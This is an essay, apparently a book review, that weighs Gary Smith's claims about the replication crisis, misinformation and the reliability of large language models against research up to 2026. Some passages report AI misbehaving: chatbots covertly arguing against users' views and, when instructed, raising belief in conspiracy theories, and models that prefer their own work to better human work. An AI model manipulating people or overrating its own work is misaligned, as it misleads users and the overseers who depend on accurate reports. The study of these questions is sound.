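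These experiments support Smith, but they measured trust in one discipline just after people had read the bad news. Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson tested trust in science more generally in 2021, with a national sample of about 4,500 Americans. Some read a news story about fraudulent research that was retracted, others a story presenting science as broken, and others a story about researchers investigating the problem. All three stories lowered trust in scientists, and the "broken" story had the broadest negative effects. None reduced support for public funding of science.

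Outside an experiment, most people never read such stories. Niels Mede and colleagues analysed a national survey of Germans and found that most had not heard of the replication crisis. Most also saw replication efforts as a sign that science checks its own work. Supporters of the far-right party AfD were more inclined to say that the crisis showed science could not be trusted, so the news may mainly supply arguments to people who are already hostile to science.

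The timing also fits Smith's argument poorly. The best known replication project in psychology appeared in 2015, and news coverage of the crisis was heavy in the following years. If that coverage had done much harm, confidence should have fallen before the pandemic, but Pew Research Center found that confidence in medical scientists rose from 84% in 2016 to 87% in early 2019. Failed replications can lower trust among people who hear about them, but there is little sign that they caused the fall since 2020.

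### How much online falsehoods change beliefs

Vaccines are Smith's strongest case because the falsehoods concern science and can affect people's health. In 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false posts about COVID-19 vaccines to about 3,000 people each in Britain and the United States, and accurate posts to a control group of about 1,000 in each country. Among people who had said they would definitely take a vaccine, the false posts lowered that intention by about six percentage points more than the accurate ones did. That is a large effect for a handful of posts, but the researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and required everyone in the first group to look at the posts.

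A small minority of users sees most of the false material on real platforms. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 American election. Such users mostly seek out material that fits their existing views, so it is less likely to change their minds.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the two kinds of evidence in 2024. They first measured how much various vaccine stories lowered people's willingness to be vaccinated, then multiplied the effects by how often Americans had seen such stories on Facebook in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 0.3% of the views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that these stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered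 them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

The most viewed unflagged story was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but many readers would have inferred that the vaccine caused the death. This supports Smith's belief that social media discouraged vaccination, but outright falsehoods caused only a small part of the harm.

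### Smith's remedies for the internet

Smith proposes requiring people to prove their identity before opening a social media account and setting a minimum age of 16 or 18. He would also prohibit users from forwarding a post until someone has fact-checked it, and he wants more and better courses on media and scientific literacy. Clegg thinks Smith's remedies for disinformation are much less likely to have an impact than his remedies for research.

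Verified identity is meant to stop bots, the automated accounts that spread disinformation. But Vosoughi's team found that bots spread true and false stories roughly equally, and false ones travelled further because people chose to share them. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007. A government study found that malicious comments fell by only about one percentage point, and in 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012.

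Lumley objects that identity and age checks would make social media much less valuable, especially in countries with less liberal speech laws. People with the fewest other ways to form communities would lose the most. A dissident or a gay teenager in a hostile town, for example, may dare to speak only under a false name.

A minimum age also targets the wrong people. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake news articles in 2016 as users under 30. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, so a country can enforce such a rule on a large scale. But we can't tell from that total how many teenagers stopped using social media, and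 some soon found ways around the age checks.

Australia's parliament passed the law to protect young people's safety and mental health, not their trust in science, and the number of closed accounts does not measure that trust. The law would also do little to block disinformation, because under-16s can still watch YouTube without logging in. However, it partly answers one of Lumley's objections, since platforms must offer a way to prove age without government identity documents.

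The ban on forwarding unchecked posts is the most drastic proposal. Lumley accepts that it would have benefits if feasible, but warns that it would hurt the few people who provide good information more than the many who provide noise. His example is the brief Russian mutiny of June 2023, when many people missed the old Twitter as a fast source of news with a clear origin. A large experiment during the 2020 American election supports him. Researchers working with Meta removed all reshared posts from the feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook users for three months. These users saw less material from untrustworthy sources, but they also learned less news, and their political opinions did not detectably change. Fact-checking would also not have stopped the *Chicago Tribune* story, because it was true.

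Media literacy courses have the best evidence. In Bihar, a poor state in northern India, researchers ran a trial with more than 13,000 teenagers in 583 villages. Half took four classroom sessions on judging health information, and the rest had English lessons. The first group became clearly better at telling true claims from false ones and were still better four months later. So were their parents, who had not attended. Shorter lessons are less effective. When Guess and colleagues showed people a list of tips for spotting false news, the tips helped Americans but had no effect in rural India.

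Even a good course mainly teaches people to judge claims, but most people cannot check a vaccine trial themselves and have to decide whom to believe. *Science denial from post-truth to post-trust* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that people generally trust sources with a good reputation in their community, and that the trouble starts when a whole community trusts the wrong ones. A student who learns to check where a claim comes from will still reject good evidence if everyone at home regards the scientists behind it as opponents.

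## What the book says about AI and how it has held up

### From data mining to language models

Smith titled the book's two AI chapters "Overpromising and Underdelivering" and "Artificial Unintelligence". They include what Harris calls a "potted history" of failed predictions.

Smith often returns to this history. On a Pomona College podcast, he quoted the researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. They proposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* (Mind Matters, 2024), he recalled that Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

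Those forecasts were badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. But the programs of the time mostly followed rules that people had written by hand, so their failure is weak evidence about what large language models (LLMs) can do. Smith needs a separate argument about how LLMs work to support conclusions about their abilities.

An LLM is trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Smith argues that nothing in this training connects words to the things they refer to, so the model cannot tell a true sentence from a false one and is bound to be unreliable.

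He treats this as an extension of his case against data mining. In *Generative AI*, a Pomona College interview, he calls AI "data mining on steroids", and in *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (Mind Matters, 2026) he says LLMs search for patterns in words, whereas older algorithms searched for them in numbers. One of his examples of the older kind is a study that linked Google searches for the word "debt" to the Dow Jones share index. Over the seven years of data used in the study, trading on this pattern would have earned 23.0% a year, against 2.2% for holding the shares. In the next seven years it would have earned 2.81%, against 8.60%.

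Smith's comparison is only partly fair. The "debt" pattern was probably a coincidence, and it vanished in fresh data. Most of what an LLM learns about language still holds in new text, or it could not write coherent paragraphs about subjects that didn't appear in quite that form in its training data. Smith's argument about truth is stronger, since a sentence can fit the patterns of English perfectly and still be false.

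The comparison also works better for investing, where coincidental patterns are common. In Mind Matters' *Illusions*, Smith reports that ten mutual funds run entirely by AI had opened by the end of 2024. All had done worse than the S&P 500 index, and five had closed. On average they lost 1.50% a year while the index gained 8.55%. Most funds run by people trail the index too, but seldom by ten points a year.

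### GPT-3 and the stairs

The book describes several conversations with GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020. In one, Smith asked whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Of the four answers, which he had already published in January 2022, two were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" According to Harris, Smith explained the answers by saying that GPT-3 exists in "Math World" and not in the physical world.

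On 18 March 2022 Smith asked the same question twice more, and both times GPT-3 advised against it. OpenAI had disclosed that it hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and Smith suggested in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* that they were correcting bad answers by hand. He tried new questions, including whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 first replied that there was no definitive answer, but a day later it recommended the match. Smith compared the system to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside.

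Andrew Gelman wrote about the story on his blog, under a title about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire copywriters to edit answers. Smith then said he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed the title.

The contractors had in fact worked on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI made its default in late January 2022, after Smith's first test. They wrote example answers to a wide range of requests and ranked the program's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained the new version on the examples and the rankings, which would explain why GPT-3 did better in March.

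Some of the overnight changes in GPT-3's answers may have been luck, because GPT-3 chooses each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Smith was also retesting questions that it had just answered badly. If it gave a sensible answer half the time, half of those failures would become successes the next day with no change to the model. But Smith listed five questions with vague answers on 18 March and clear ones on 19 March, and at that rate all five would improve by luck only about 3% of the time. Either he left out questions that did not improve or something did change. Gelman thought an unannounced update was possible.

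In 2023 Harris repeated the stairs question on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's newer GPT-4. It consistently advised him not to try it. The chatbot also made simple arithmetic mistakes, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that belongs to Math World. Harris concluded that LLMs are more useful and more dangerous than Smith allows, because good advice on some questions encourages people to believe bad advice on others.

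### Whether reliability requires understanding

Smith claims that LLMs don't understand language, and he infers from this that they will perform unreliably. Machine translation is the best evidence that the inference fails. Lumley recalls that in about 2003 many computational linguists, perhaps most, would have said that good translation required some sort of understanding and could not come from correlations alone. Google Translate and its competitors showed that they were wrong. One could reply that these programs must understand something after all, but then learning from correlations can produce understanding, which weakens Smith's claim that LLMs have none.

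Smith sometimes separates the two claims. In *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI* (Mind Matters, 2023), he calls the debate over the definition of intelligence a distraction and says the question that matters is whether computers are competent enough to be trusted with particular tasks. ChatGPT often wasn't competent enough that year. It solved the usual three-door version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, but with ten doors it advised against switching, on the mistaken ground that 1/8 is less than 1/10.

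Smith also lists mistakes like these that had consequences outside puzzles. Air Canada lost a case after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a New York court sanctioned lawyers whose ChatGPT-written filing cited nonexistent cases. These examples show that LLMs can fail badly, but not how often they do, because nobody counted the conversations that went well.

Smith also tested chatbots on "90-degree tic-tac-toe", in which the players turn the board on its side. Turning the board doesn't change the game, but four chatbots discussed which direction would be harder for experts. Gelman published the results in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). Two readers then tried o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model. One got the correct answer that the rotation makes no strategic difference, and the other got much the same nonsense as Smith had.

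Smith concluded that people don't need an LLM if they know the answer and can't trust it if they don't. Gelman replied that many experts don't know the answer but can test a suggested one, for example by running code. How useful an unreliable program is depends largely on how easily someone can check its work.

### Smith's tests of newer models

In October 2025 Smith tested GPT-5 on the comedian Will Rogers's joke that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. This is possible if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average but above California's, so the joke is at the Californians' expense. Suppose three Oklahomans score 90, 100 and 110, and two Californians score 70 and 80. If the Oklahoman who scored 90 moves, Oklahoma's average rises from 100 to 105 and California's from 75 to 80.

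Mind Matters' *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent* reports that GPT-5 recognised the paradox but explained it wrongly in five of six attempts, each time assuming that Californians were the more intelligent group. In one attempt it gave Oklahoma an average of 95, California 105 and the migrants 100, but with those numbers both averages would fall.

This test is better than most of Smith's because he reported all six attempts. The sample is still small, and five failures are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. Even 36% would be poor for a puzzle with its own Wikipedia page. Smith argues that more data and bigger models can't help, since GPT-5 had plainly seen the explanation already. But one model's failure can't establish that, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models.

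Smith nearly repeated his 2022 mistake in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (Mind Matters, 2026). He asked Google's Gemini 3 to draw a possum with five labelled body parts, a task that GPT-5 had failed, and it labelled them correctly on two successive days. Smith suspected that Google's trainers had seen his example, especially when a request for six parts produced labels such as "fileiinspie". But when he tried the original request again, the labels were wrong. This time he changed his mind before publishing, and wrote that random variation makes LLMs hard to test as well as hard to use.

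His general position has changed less. In January 2026 he accepted that training by experts in a field can make LLMs useful, but said that trainers can't anticipate every question and that many decisions need probability judgements that LLMs can't make. In June he wrote in *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?* (Mind Matters, 2026) that LLMs had so far "chalked up few successes and lots of collateral damage".

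### AI's record in 2026

That verdict was already hard to defend in June. The Decoder had reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, and larger results followed. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote that the proof had a certificate from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows logically from earlier ones. People can accept a proof checked this way without trusting the model that found it or deciding whether the model understands mathematics.

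Failures are still common. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten. But mathematicians can discard the failures and keep the proofs that pass checking.

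The results in physics are similar, though the checking is less certain. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, tested AI agents on research problems and let them use the tools a physicist would have. The problems were unpublished, so the agents could not have copied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 for work that might take an expert a day. The researchers had first marked several correct answers wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

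A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, though. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached a right answer by steps that did not support it. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results and then to work out what would follow if the theoretical assumptions changed. Without outside tools, the models' accuracy was 49% to 68% on the derivations and 19% to 74% on the changed problems. With tools, four models completed more of the changed problems, but conceptual errors persisted.

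Smith wrote in 2022 that reacting to novel situations is a benchmark of genuine intelligence. The newest models do very well by that measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

Smith's doubts hold up best on open-ended work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault if nobody else is checking. Smith predicted trouble with judgement, but he expected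 it to come with failure at hard technical problems, and it hasn't.

### Whether LLMs have amplified falsehood

In the Pomona College interview about the book, Smith forecast that LLMs would "amplify the firehose of falsehoods enormously". The forecast is easiest to defend as a claim about volume, since many AI-written articles are dull rather than false. Smith has since cited an estimate that AI now writes more than half of the articles on the internet. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles in 2025, but found that AI-written articles made up only about 14% of those in Google's search results.

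LLMs have also become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, with almost 77,000 British adults, supports Smith more directly because it found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

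However, persuasion seems to need the listener's attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points. Few people will have a long argument with a propagandist's chatbot, so the larger figure is better evidence of what is possible than of what is happening online.

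Known influence campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to The Record, the Russians used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranians placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little notice. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and it can't monitor people who run an LLM on their own computers.

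Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found one misleading and none false. That is surprising if, as Smith says, this type of program can't tell true from false.

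The same technique can also promote conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello's team told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against them. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. Smith was right that LLMs would make convincing falsehoods easy to produce. Whether LLMs spread more falsehood than they correct depends on who instructs them, and nobody has yet measured this outside experiments.

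### AI-written papers and AI checks on research

In the *Generative AI* interview, Smith predicted fake research papers, and by June 2026 he was blaming LLMs for adding to the replication crisis. The clearest evidence comes from papers that use NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted those that linked a single factor, such as a nutrient in the blood, to a single disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024.

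Each of these papers may report only one test and look respectable by itself. Together they amount to a huge search through the survey, and the searches that found nothing mostly stay unpublished. Suchak's team applied a correction for multiple tests to 28 of the papers, all on depression, and only 13 of the 28 links were still significant. The team also found papers that used only some of the available years or age groups without giving a reason, a common sign of data torturing.

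It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Suchak's team suspected that authors were using it to turn out papers from a template, but could not tell which authors had. The rise began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, and companies were selling ready-made papers long before then. LLMs make these companies' work cheaper and can reword a template, which makes the copying harder for journals to detect.

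AI can make checking easier too. In 2026 Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro published a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on automated checks of 4,452 replication packages, the files of data and code that economists post with their articles. Few people would volunteer to check thousands of these by hand. Despite their name, the packages mainly allow tests of reproducibility, meaning whether the same data and code give the same result, and a study based on tortured data can pass. But a program that can run the code can also rerun it with other reasonable analytical choices and show how often the result holds.
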